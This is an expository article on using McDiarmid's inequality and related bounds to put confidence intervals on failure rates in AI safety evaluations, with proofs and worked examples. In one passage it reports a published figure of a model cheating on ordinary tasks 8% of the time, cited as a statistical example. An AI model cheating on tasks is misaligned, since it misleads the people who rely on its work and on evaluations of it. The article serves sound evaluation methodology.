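# McDiarmid's inequality and confidence intervals for failure rates in AI safety evaluations

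## What is the true failure rate that a safety evaluation tries to estimate?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something it should not do, such as helping with a weapon or cheating on a task. The tester gives the model a finite set of test cases, marks each response as a pass or a failure, and reports the share of failures. That share depends partly on luck, because other test cases, or other responses to the same ones, would have given a somewhat different number. A confidence interval is a range around the reported figure that allows for this luck. McDiarmid's inequality, also called the bounded-differences inequality, can be used to compute such a range. Published by Colin McDiarmid in 1989, it bounds the probability that a quantity computed from many independent random inputs falls far from its expected value.

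McDiarmid's inequality takes the expected value as given, so evaluators have to choose among several possible definitions of it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats evaluations as experiments. Here, an item is one test case. The model produces a response to it, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives a verdict of pass or fail. The measured rate is the share of verdicts that are failures. The true rate is the expected failure rate over a stated population of items, responses and graders.

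An evaluation that yields 1,000 verdicts, 30 of them failures, has a measured failure rate of 3%. In the simplest design, the tester collects one response to each of 1,000 separate items and uses one grader. The same totals could come from 100 prompts with ten responses each, or from 20 templates (fixed wordings with a gap for the request) with 50 requests each. In those designs some verdicts share a prompt or template, and the 30 failures may provide much less evidence.

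### Confidence level, coverage and upper limits

The confidence level, usually 95%, describes the method that produces the interval. If testers repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh random draws and computed an interval each time, coverage would be the share of those intervals that contained the true rate. A 95% method should have coverage of at least 95%, but whether it does depends on its assumptions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, examines intervals that treat every task as a separate coin flip, even though tasks share apps and scenarios. It reports under-coverage rates above 50% on realistic benchmark structures.

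For 1,000 independent items, Miller's formula gives a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), or 0.54 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured 3% gives a rough interval of 1.9% to 4.1%. This interval is two-sided, meaning it splits the 5% chance of error evenly between a true rate above the range and a true rate below it.

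A safety claim usually needs only an upper limit on the failure rate. A developer who wants to show that a model fails in fewer than 5% of cases needs an upper limit below 5%, and the lower limit of 1.9% is irrelevant. The tester can therefore put the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645 and the upper limit from 4.1% to 3.9%. Lower limits matter to someone arguing the opposite, for example that a model is too dangerous to release. The tester should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before seeing the results, because picking the more convenient one afterwards means the interval no longer has its stated coverage.

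Upper limits are also useful when a test finds no failures, because the true failure rate may still be above zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, computes that zero harmful outputs in 520 independent prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

### Several rates under one name

Coverage is defined over repetitions of the whole evaluation, but the definition doesn't specify what changes between repetitions. The tester could give the model the same 1,000 items again or draw 1,000 new ones, and these two experiments have different true failure rates.

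In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) as NIST AI 800-3. The report distinguishes the two quantities as benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those. A failure rate is one minus an accuracy, so the same distinction applies to failure rates. It matters most when the model and the grader are both deterministic. If 30 of 1,000 items fail, the same 30 will fail on every rerun. The failure rate on those items is then exactly 3% and needs no confidence interval, but the rate over all similar items is still unknown.

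Keller and colleagues compared benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's own summary, *New Report*, explains that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the items. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but makes intervals for benchmark accuracy needlessly wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the same data don't show which is better on similar questions. NIST asks evaluators to state which measure they mean.

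Most people who quote a failure rate care about more than the exact items in the test, so they need an account of where the items came from. Miller assumes that the questions were "drawn at random from a (hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions". Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language version of Miller's paper, calls this a "question universe" and argues that the average over it is the real quantity of interest, since the observed average depends on which questions happened to be drawn.

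Researchers write test items, copy them from older benchmarks, or keep the ones that gave interesting results, so the items are not random draws from a population. Some papers state the sampling assumption openly. *PersistBench* (2026), which measures failures linked to a model's long-term memory of its users, treats its prompts as a representative sample of a wider domain and computes its 95% intervals by resampling them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) takes a more defensible view, treating tasks as draws from each benchmark's own process of construction and grading. The population is then all the items the same people would have written if they had kept working in the same way. This is narrower than "harmful requests" but less clearly defined than a list. A tester can make the sampling assumption true by first writing a large pool of items, which serves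 as the population, and then picking the test set from it with a random number generator.

The rate of flagged harm can also differ from the rate of real harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) study attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and distinguish the criteria that define a harmful response from the judge that testers use to detect one. Testers want to know how often responses meet the criteria, but their data show how often the judge flags them. Suppose that in the running example 5 of the 30 flagged responses are harmless, and that the grader passed 15 harmful ones among the other 970. Real harm then occurred in 40 of the 1,000 responses, or 4%. A confidence interval around 3% accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but not for the grader's errors. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from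 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

The failure rate can also depend on whether it counts prompts or responses. In an example Kaur takes from the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic gave the model 328 held-out prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four cases in which a response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four prompts out of 328 gives a confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so the rate per response can't be calculated from it.

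A release decision depends on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur shows that a clean test result puts no upper limit on this rate without an assumption linking the test items to real use. Suppose a model fails on every request in one language and on no others. If 3% of the test items are in that language, the measured rate will be about 3%. In a country where 40% of requests are in that language, the deployment rate is 40%, even though the interval was correct for the population of test items. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) has a checklist for benchmark authors that includes calibrating their rates against how common the behaviour is in real use and adding explicit safety margins when extrapolating to deployment.

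### What an interval generalises over

In all of these cases, an interval generalises only over what the tester sampled at random, and whatever the tester held fixed becomes part of the definition of the rate. In the running example, only the items are sampled at random, so the full statement is that this version of the model, with these settings, receives a fail mark from this grader on about 3% of items from this item distribution. Kaur likewise denies that a harm rate is a property of the model, because changing the elicitation procedure or the scoring rule changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

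Holding conditions such as the model or the prompt wording fixed is legitimate and often sensible, but it narrows the claim. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates how much this can matter, using simulated data in which language models grade 120 short texts. A coefficient from 0 to 1 measures how well the scores would generalize to other conditions. With one model and one wording of the grading instructions, repeated runs agree at about 0.93, which is the correct figure for a claim about only that model and wording. For a claim that also covers other acceptable models and wordings, the coefficient for a single run is 0.74.

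Adding test items does not reduce the error from parts of an evaluation that stay fixed, such as the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Hardy and colleagues analysed results from 22 benchmarks for AI agents, including a main set of nine that each had only two or three scaffolds. They estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of scaffold. Their results concern rankings, but the same arithmetic applies to a failure rate because averaging over items reduces only the error that varies from item to item.

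### One small evaluation, read in two ways

Suppose a tester collects 20 responses to each of ten items. Nine items produce no failures, and the tenth produces 6 failures in its 20 responses. The measured failure rate is 6 out of 200, or 3%.

If the ten items are fixed, the only randomness is in the responses, and only the tenth item shows any variation. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, so a rough interval for the failure rate on these ten items, two standard errors either way, runs from 1% to 5%.

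If the ten items are a random sample, the tester has ten independent observations, which are the items' failure rates. Nine are zero and one is 30%. The standard error of their average is 3 percentage points, three times the earlier figure. An interval of two standard errors either side of the average would run from below zero to 9%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the lower end is a sign that the approximation is poor with so few items. Even so, the uncertainty is real. Suppose one item in twenty in the population fails 30% of the time and the rest never fail, so that the true rate is 1.5%. A tester who draws ten items will then miss the items that fail about 60% of the time, and will report no failures in 200 verdicts.

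Miller's analysis shows why extra responses cannot fix this. Let x be an item's own failure probability, n the number of items and K the number of responses per item. The variance of the measured rate (the square of its standard error) is

Var(x) / n + E[σ²] / (nK),

where σ² is the variance of a single verdict on a given item and E[σ²] is its average over items. The second term is luck in the responses, and it shrinks as K grows. The first is luck in the choice of items, and only a larger n reduces it. Reading the items as fixed amounts to dropping the first term.

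The balance between the terms varies a good deal in practice. NIST's summary describes two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question, but varied more between questions, when solving word problems about small tables than when judging whether arguments are logically valid. Tasks with the same average can therefore have quite different amounts of uncertainty about new questions.

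Published safety results can be read both ways. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's own tests, gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. If the figure describes only those scenarios, the company can make it as precise as it likes by running each one more times. But if it is meant to estimate how often the model cheats on tasks of that kind, it still rests on only 25 scenarios, and repeating them doesn't change that.

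## What does McDiarmid's inequality say, and where does its proof need independence?

McDiarmid's inequality applies to a score f(X_1, …, X_n), which is a number computed from independent random inputs. The inputs do not have to be numbers. In the running example, the score is the measured rate, and there are 1,000 inputs, one per item. Each input covers everything random about its item: the wording, the model's response, and any randomness in the grader.

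Each input has a bounded-difference constant, c_i, which is the most the score can change when only the i-th input is replaced. In the running example, replacing one item changes at most one of the 1,000 verdicts, so every c_i for the measured failure rate is 0.001.

If the inputs are independent, then for every t > 0

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σc_i²).

Here E[f] is the expected score, exp(x) means e to the power x, and Σc_i² is the sum of the squared constants. The same limit applies to the chance that the score falls short of its expected value by t or more. Adding the two chances gives the two-sided form:

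P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σc_i²).

In the running example, Σc_i² is 1,000 × 0.001², or 0.001. For a gap of five percentage points, t is 0.05 and the two-sided bound is 2 exp(−5), or about 1.3%. The tester can calculate this bound before running the evaluation, because the formula doesn't use the true rate or the number of failures.

Learning theorists still use the inequality in this form. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) includes it as a lemma that allows each input to come from a different set of possible values.

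### From Hoeffding to McDiarmid

McDiarmid's inequality grew out of a simpler one for sums. Wassily Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994) gives an upper bound on the probability that a sum of independent, bounded random variables exceeds its mean by a given amount. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995.

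Hoeffding also indicated that the argument should work for martingales. A martingale is a sequence of random values in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current one. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. The course notes *Details and Complements for Lecture 6* (2021) suggest that Kazuoki Azuma was the first to work through the details. Azuma's *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables* (1967) is mainly about how such sums behave in the long run, and it includes the exponential bounds as preliminary lemmas.

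Other mathematicians then applied the martingale method to quantities that are not sums. Lugosi's lecture slides list Yurinskii in 1974, Milman and Schechtman in 1986, and Shamir and Spencer in 1987, all before McDiarmid's 1989 survey. The thesis *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* credits Schechtman, and Shamir and Spencer, with observing the bounded-differences inequality, and McDiarmid's exposition with making it popular. As a result of this history, names vary, and some authors call the same theorem the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.

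McDiarmid's inequality gives a tighter bound than applying Azuma's inequality directly. If a martingale can move up or down by at most c_i at step i, the Azuma–Hoeffding bound is exp(−t² / (2Σc_i²)). McDiarmid's exponent is four times as large, which makes the interval half as wide. The monograph *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) illustrates the difference with a problem equivalent to throwing n balls at random into n boxes and counting the empty ones. The count is not a sum of independent variables, since a ball that misses one box must land in another, but moving a single ball changes it by at most one. With 1,000 balls, the expected number of empty boxes is about 368. The 95% interval extends 86 either side of that figure under Azuma–Hoeffding and 43 under McDiarmid's inequality.

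### Looking at the inputs one at a time

The proof starts by imagining that the tester has drawn all the inputs but looks at them one by one. Before the first look, the tester's forecast of the score is E[f]. After each look, the tester updates the forecast to the expected score given the inputs seen so far. Let M_k be the forecast after k inputs. Then M_0 is E[f], and M_n is the score itself, because nothing is left to learn. If D_k is the change in the forecast at the k-th look, the changes add up to the whole gap:

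f − E[f] = D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n.

Suppose the true rate in the running example is 3%. The forecast of the measured rate starts at 3%. It rises to (1 + 999 × 0.03) / 1,000, or 3.097%, if the first verdict is a failure, and falls to 2.997% if it is a pass. If the first 500 verdicts include 20 failures, the forecast is then 3.5%, because another 15 failures are expected in the remaining 500.

Given the earlier inputs, each change in the forecast averages zero. In the example, a 3% chance of rising by 0.097 percentage points balances a 97% chance of falling by 0.003 points. This holds in general because the forecast made before seeing an input already averages over that input's possible values. The forecasts are therefore a martingale, even if the inputs depend on each other. Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* defines the sequence without assuming independence.

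### The step that needs independence

Next, we need to show that seeing any single input can't move the forecast very far. With the first k − 1 inputs fixed, we compare two values, a and b, that the k-th input might take. In each case, the forecast is an average of the score over all the ways the remaining inputs might turn out.

Independence means that learning the k-th input does not change the distribution of the inputs still to come. The two forecasts therefore average over the same possible futures with the same probabilities. In each future, changing only the k-th input from a to b changes the score by at most c_k, so the two forecasts also differ by at most c_k.

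So, given the past, all possible values of M_k fit in an interval of length c_k. The possible values of D_k do too, because D_k is M_k minus a forecast that is already known. The interval's position may depend on earlier inputs, but its length never exceeds c_k.

Without independence, c_k no longer limits how far the forecast can move. Seeing a rather than b would also change the probabilities of the later inputs, and c_k limits only the direct effect of the k-th input on the score, not the effect of those changed probabilities. For example, if several verdicts come from one prompt, a failure on the first makes failures on the rest more likely, so the forecast rises by more than one verdict's worth.

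This step also explains the factor of four. In the running example, the first verdict moves the forecast up by 0.097 points or down by 0.003, a range of 0.1 points. Azuma's condition only limits the forecast's movement to 0.1 points in either direction, which allows a range of 0.2. The exponent in the bound is inversely proportional to the square of the range, so doubling the range divides the exponent by four.

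The inputs don't need to have the same distribution. The tester can draw half the items from requests about weapons and half from requests about fraud, with different failure rates, as long as the draws are independent. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) wrote a computer-checked proof of the inequality, which required them to state every assumption. They assume independence but allow each input its own distribution. To avoid the abstract definition of conditional expectation, they define the forecasts directly as averages over the unseen inputs. Their proof therefore uses independence earlier than the argument above does, to show that the forecasts form a martingale.

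### From small steps to an exponential bound

The gap between the score and its expected value is now a sum of n changes, each of which averages zero given the past and lies within a known range. A simple way to finish would be to add up the variances of the changes, which works because the changes are uncorrelated. A variable confined to an interval of length c has a variance of at most c²/4, so Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of a large deviation using only the variance, gives a bound of Σc_i² / (4t²). In the running example, this limits the chance of a gap of five points or more to 10%, compared with 1.3% from McDiarmid's inequality.

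The better bound comes from working with exponentials. Choose a positive number s, to be fixed later. The score exceeds its expected value by t or more exactly when exp(s(f − E[f])) is at least exp(st). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random variable reaches a level L with probability at most its mean divided by L. Therefore

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st) × E[exp(s(D_1 + … + D_n))].

The remaining problem is the expected value on the right. Hoeffding's lemma handles one change at a time. If D averages zero and lies in an interval of length c, then

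E[exp(sD)] ≤ exp(s²c² / 8).

*Details and Complements for Lecture 6* has a short proof of the lemma. Let K(s) be the natural logarithm of E[exp(sD)]. Then K(0) = 0, and the slope of K at s = 0 is also zero because D has mean zero. The second derivative of K at s is the variance D would have if we multiplied the probability of each value of D by exp(sD) and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. Changing the probabilities doesn't move D outside its interval, so this variance is at most c²/4 for every s. Integrating this bound twice from s = 0 shows that K(s) is at most s²c²/8.

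The lemma uses only the length of the interval, so its bound must cover the worst case, in which D is at each end half the time. For a single verdict, that means a failure rate of 50% and a variance of 0.25. At a failure rate of 3%, the variance is only 0.029. McDiarmid's inequality gives the same bound in both cases, so bounds that use the variance can be much tighter for rare failures.

To combine the changes, start with the last. Once the first n − 1 inputs are known, D_1 to D_(n−1) are known too, and only D_n is still random. Averaging over it contributes a factor of at most exp(s²c_n² / 8). The same argument then removes D_(n−1), and so on back to the first. The changes themselves need not be independent of one another, since the lemma applies to each of them given its own past. Multiplying the n factors gives

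P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st + s²Σc_i² / 8).

This bound holds for every positive s, so we can choose the s that makes it smallest. The exponent is quadratic in s and reaches its minimum, −2t² / Σc_i², at s = 4t / Σc_i². Substituting this s gives the one-sided inequality. Replacing f with −f leaves the constants c_i unchanged and gives the same bound for the other side.

### The half-width

A confidence interval comes from running the formula backwards. Let δ be the accepted chance of error, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Setting the two-sided bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width:

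t = √(Σc_i² × ln(2/δ) / 2).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the score f is within t of its expected value, so the interval from f − t to f + t contains the expected value. The derivation involves no approximation, so coverage is at least 1 − δ for any number of independent inputs. For an upper limit alone, ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) in the formula for t.

For a plain pass/fail average over n independent items, each c_i is 1/n, so Σc_i² = n × 1/n² = 1/n. The half-width is then √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, this is 4.3 percentage points, whether the evaluation found 30 failures or 300.

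Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 already gives exactly this half-width. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* derives Hoeffding's inequality as a special case by applying McDiarmid's to a sum. A "McDiarmid interval" for a plain average is therefore the same as a Hoeffding interval. This is also true for a weighted average of independent verdicts, where c_i is the weight of the i-th verdict. The extra generality of McDiarmid's inequality matters when the score is not a sum, or when one random input affects several verdicts.

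### A thousand copies of one coin flip

The simplest violation of independence is for every verdict to be a copy of the others. Suppose someone flips one fair coin and records a failure on all n items if it lands heads and a pass on all n if it lands tails. Each verdict is a failure with probability 1/2, so the expected measured rate is 1/2. But the measured rate is always 0 or 1, so it differs from its expected value by 1/2 every time.

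A tester who treats the n verdicts as independent inputs would set every c_i to 1/n. With t = 1/2, the two-sided formula then gives an upper bound of 2 exp(−n/2) on the probability of such a miss, even though the real probability is 1. The bound is 1.3% for ten verdicts and about 10 to the power −217 for 1,000.

The resulting interval also fails. If the coin lands tails, the tester sees no failures in 1,000 verdicts and reports a 95% interval from 0% to 4.3%. If it lands heads, the interval runs from 95.7% to 100%. Neither interval contains 50%, so this nominal 95% method has zero coverage.

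Changing one verdict in a list of n, while leaving the others alone, moves the average by at most 1/n however the verdicts came about, so checking the constants would not have revealed the problem. The proof fails at the step that compares two forecasts under the same possible futures. Before the first verdict is seen, the forecast of the measured rate is 1/2. Afterwards it is 0 or 1, because the first verdict settles all the rest. The first change in the forecast therefore has a range of 1 instead of 1/n, and every later change is zero.

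Using those actual ranges restores a correct bound. Dubhashi (1998), in *Martingales and Locality in Distributed Computing*, points out that a corollary near the end of McDiarmid's survey gives a stronger version of the theorem, which limits the changes in the forecast directly and does not require independence. For the copied coin, its constants are 1 for the first verdict and 0 for the others, so the bound on a miss of 1/2 becomes 2 exp(−1/2), or about 1.2. This bound is true but vacuous, because no probability can exceed 1. The tester would get the same bound by treating the coin as the evaluation's only random input, since replacing it can change the score by 1.

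Real evaluations rarely copy verdicts, but the same failure can occur in milder form when some verdicts carry information about others. Dependence isn't always harmful. If the verdicts came in pairs of opposites, the measured rate would be exactly 1/2 every time, and the ordinary bound would still hold. Independence is sufficient for the bound, but without it the formula might give an interval that is far too narrow or wider than necessary. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (Zhang, 2021) proves versions of the inequality for dependent inputs, but to use them the tester must know which inputs can depend on which.

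### Distance from which value?

Even with independent inputs, the theorem limits only how far the score is likely to fall from its own expected value. It does not identify that value, so it can be used when the value is unknown. Zhao gives the example of the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points of a random network so that no two linked points match. Shamir and Spencer showed in 1987 that, for a network of n points, this number rarely differs from its expected value by more than a few multiples of √n, and they did so without knowing that value.

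An evaluator does need to know what the mean represents, since the mix of test items may differ from the mix in real use. Suppose a tester draws 500 items from a category in which the model fails 1% of the time and 500 from a category in which it fails 5% of the time. The expected measured rate is 3%. If nine in ten real requests belong to the safer category and the rest to the other, the rate over real requests is 1.4%. With a million items split evenly, the half-width shrinks to 0.14 percentage points, but the interval is still centered near 3%.

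In this case the tester can correct the score by weighting the categories in proportion to real use. Each item in the safer category then has weight 0.9/500, each item in the other has weight 0.1/500, and the expected score is the 1.4% that the tester wanted. But the score now depends mostly on the 500 items in the safer category, so Σc_i² rises from 0.001 to 0.00164, and the half-width for the original 1,000 items grows from 4.3 to 5.5 percentage points.

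A score that is not an average can be biased even when the items are well chosen and the grader makes no mistakes. For example, the highest measured rate among several categories tends to overstate the highest true rate.

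## How wide are the intervals when the items are independent?

For n independent items, McDiarmid's 95% half-width works out at about 1.36/√n, and a one-sided upper limit adds about 1.22/√n to the measured rate.

| Independent items | Two-sided half-width | Margin for a one-sided upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 19.2 points | 17.3 points |
| 100 | 13.6 points | 12.2 points |
| 400 | 6.8 points | 6.1 points |
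| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |

Halving the half-width requires four times as many items, and a half-width of one percentage point requires 18,445. Most safety test sets are far smaller. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual datasets for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers test on as few as 40. With 40 items, the half-width is 21 percentage points.

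In the running example, McDiarmid's two-sided interval runs from 0% (the formula gives −1.3%) to 7.3%. The exact interval for the same data runs from 2.0% to 4.3%.

### Four upper limits from the same data

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails on fewer than 5% of items. Whether 30 failures in 1,000 are few enough to show this depends on the method. The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits from four methods, both for this result and for when no item fails. All four methods guarantee their coverage for independent items.

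| Method | 30 failures in 1,000 | 0 failures in 520 | Clean items needed to show a rate below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 4.05% | 0.57% | 299 |
| Relative entropy | 4.51% | 0.57% | 299 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 5.33% | 1.66% | 862 |
| McDiarmid | 6.87% | 5.37% | 14,979 |

The first two methods support the developer's claim and the other two don't.

If each item fails independently with probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The exact upper limit is the highest p at which a count of 30 or fewer has at least a 5% chance. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), a paper on passing questions between cheaper and more expensive models, includes a proof that this limit is a quantile of a beta distribution. For x failures in n items, the parameters are x + 1 and n − x, here 31 and 970, which give a 95% quantile of 4.05%.

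The items do not have to be equally hard for the failure count to be binomial. An item drawn at random from the item distribution fails with probability equal to the true rate, before we know which item it is. But if the tester fixes in advance how many items come from each category, the count is no longer exactly binomial.

**Relative entropy.** This method, also called the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, measures how far apart two failure rates a and q are by

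kl(a, q) = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

If the true rate is q, the chance of a measured rate of a or lower (for a below q) is at most exp(−n × kl(a, q)). Setting this bound equal to 5% gives kl(0.03, q) = ln 20 / 1,000, or 0.002996. There is no simple formula for q, but we can find it quickly by trial and error. kl(0.03, q) is 0.00295 at q = 4.50% and 0.00302 at q = 4.52%, so the upper limit is 4.51%. The bound also holds for independent items from fixed categories, and for graded scores between 0 and 1.

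**Empirical Bernstein.** Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published this bound in 2009. It uses the sample variance V, which the tester computes from the verdicts, and adds a correction because V is itself uncertain:

upper limit = measured rate + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

In the example, V is 0.0291 and ln(2/δ) is 3.689. The square-root term is 1.47 percentage points and the correction is 0.86, so adding both to the observed failure rate of 3% gives an upper bound of 5.33%.

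**McDiarmid.** The margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.87 points, and the limit is 6.87%.

### Where the extra width comes from

McDiarmid's formula always assumes the variance of a 50% failure rate, which is 8.6 times the variance at 3%. Interval width scales with the square root of the variance, so at a 3% failure rate the interval is 2.9 times as wide as it needs to be.

A smaller part of the excess would remain even at a failure rate of 50%. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts, for which the 95% exact interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. McDiarmid's runs from 38.9% to 61.1%, about a third wider, even though the variance is 0.25. It is wider because an exponential bound on a tail probability is larger than the probability itself. This alone makes McDiarmid's interval 1.39 times as wide as the normal approximation's. Together, the two factors explain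 why McDiarmid's half-width in the running example is 4.1 times that of the normal interval. To get a half-width of one point at a 3% failure rate, the normal formula requires about 1,120 items, and McDiarmid's requires 16.5 times as many.

The relative-entropy form avoids the larger of the two losses. When a and q are close, kl(a, q) is roughly (a − q)² divided by twice the variance, so a small variance makes the exponent large. Because kl(a, q) is never smaller than 2(a − q)², the exponent in McDiarmid's bound, *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calls the relative-entropy form a tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality. If the true rate were 6.87%, McDiarmid's upper limit, the chance of 30 or fewer failures would be at most 5% by McDiarmid's bound and below one in two million by the relative-entropy bound.

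The empirical Bernstein bound also adapts to the variance, but its correction term is large in small samples. With 1,000 items, its upper limit is lower than the one from McDiarmid's formula when the measured rate is below about 14%. With 100 items, it is lower only if there is at most one failure. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found a similar reversal when it compared a Hoeffding bound with a Bernstein bound for certifying that a language model's error rate stays below a target. In 3,580 paired comparisons at targets of 20% or lower, the Bernstein bound certified every case that Hoeffding's did. At a target of 30%, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 cases and the Bernstein bound certified 35.

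Adapting to the variance is especially useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same items. Each item then scores 1 if only the new version fails, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. Most scores are 0, so the variance is small, but the exact interval doesn't apply because the score has three possible values. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves and check the result on a benchmark, combines two of the methods above. It uses relative entropy to put an upper limit on the average squared score, then uses that limit in Bernstein's inequality in place of the unknown variance. If the two versions get different verdicts on 30 of 1,000 items, this method's one-sided margin is 2.1 points. McDiarmid's inequality gives 7.7 points, because replacing one item can now change the average by 2/1,000.

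### When no item fails

If a model with failure rate p faces n independent items, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. The exact upper limit after a run with no failures is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The relative entropy bound gives the same limit. With a = 0, kl(0, q) is −ln(1 − q), so the bound exp(−n × kl(0, q)) equals (1 − q)^n, the exact probability of passing every item at failure rate q.

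Since ln 20 is about 3, the exact limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. McDiarmid's limit after a clean run is still 1.22/√n. Ten times as many clean items therefore cut the exact limit to about a tenth but McDiarmid's only to about a third, so McDiarmid's disadvantage grows as the target gets stricter. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 clean items with the exact method and 14,979 with McDiarmid's. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 and about 1.5 million.

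Some published limits for zero failures come from two-sided intervals. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the total error chance. For 520 items with no failures and 95% confidence, this gives 0.71%, compared with 0.57% for the one-sided limit. Both are correct, but a reader comparing two reports needs to know which limit each one used.

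A tester can also calculate how often an unsafe model would pass the test. Kaur tabulates the chance of observing no failures for several failure rates and test sizes.

| True failure rate | 250 items | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

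The first three sizes are those of XSTest's safe prompts, AdvBench and a subset of SafetyBench, all of which are public. A model that fails on one item in a thousand would get through a test the size of AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. This is not the probability that a model with a clean result fails at that rate, which would also require a prior estimate of how common such models are.

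If the true failure rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 items to keep the chance of observing no failures below 5%. It needs 2,995 items if the rate is 0.1%, and 299,572 if it is 0.001%. Of the eight suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 items and none has as many as 2,995.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift someone's beliefs about whether a model fails at some rate or at half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 items without a failure reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. In the second case, a single failure among the 520 items would raise the odds by a factor of 1.5, so it would be stronger evidence than a clean run.

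Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. A benchmark that is large enough to support the claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time may therefore be much too small to show that a new version has halved the rate. These figures are for prompts drawn independently.

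### Normal and Wilson intervals

The normal approximation gives an upper limit of 3.9% in the running example, lower than any in the table above, but its coverage is only approximate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times.

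With 100 items, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed verdicts many times, also had coverage below 95%. On real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others were a single point because a model got every question right or every question wrong.

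The 92.5% is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, and safety evaluations usually concern low rates, where the normal interval is much worse. For example, consider a true failure rate of 3% and 100 items. With no failures, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. With one failure, its upper end is 2.95%, so it misses again. These two results have a combined probability of 19%, and a few very high counts add a little more, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate about 80% of the time.

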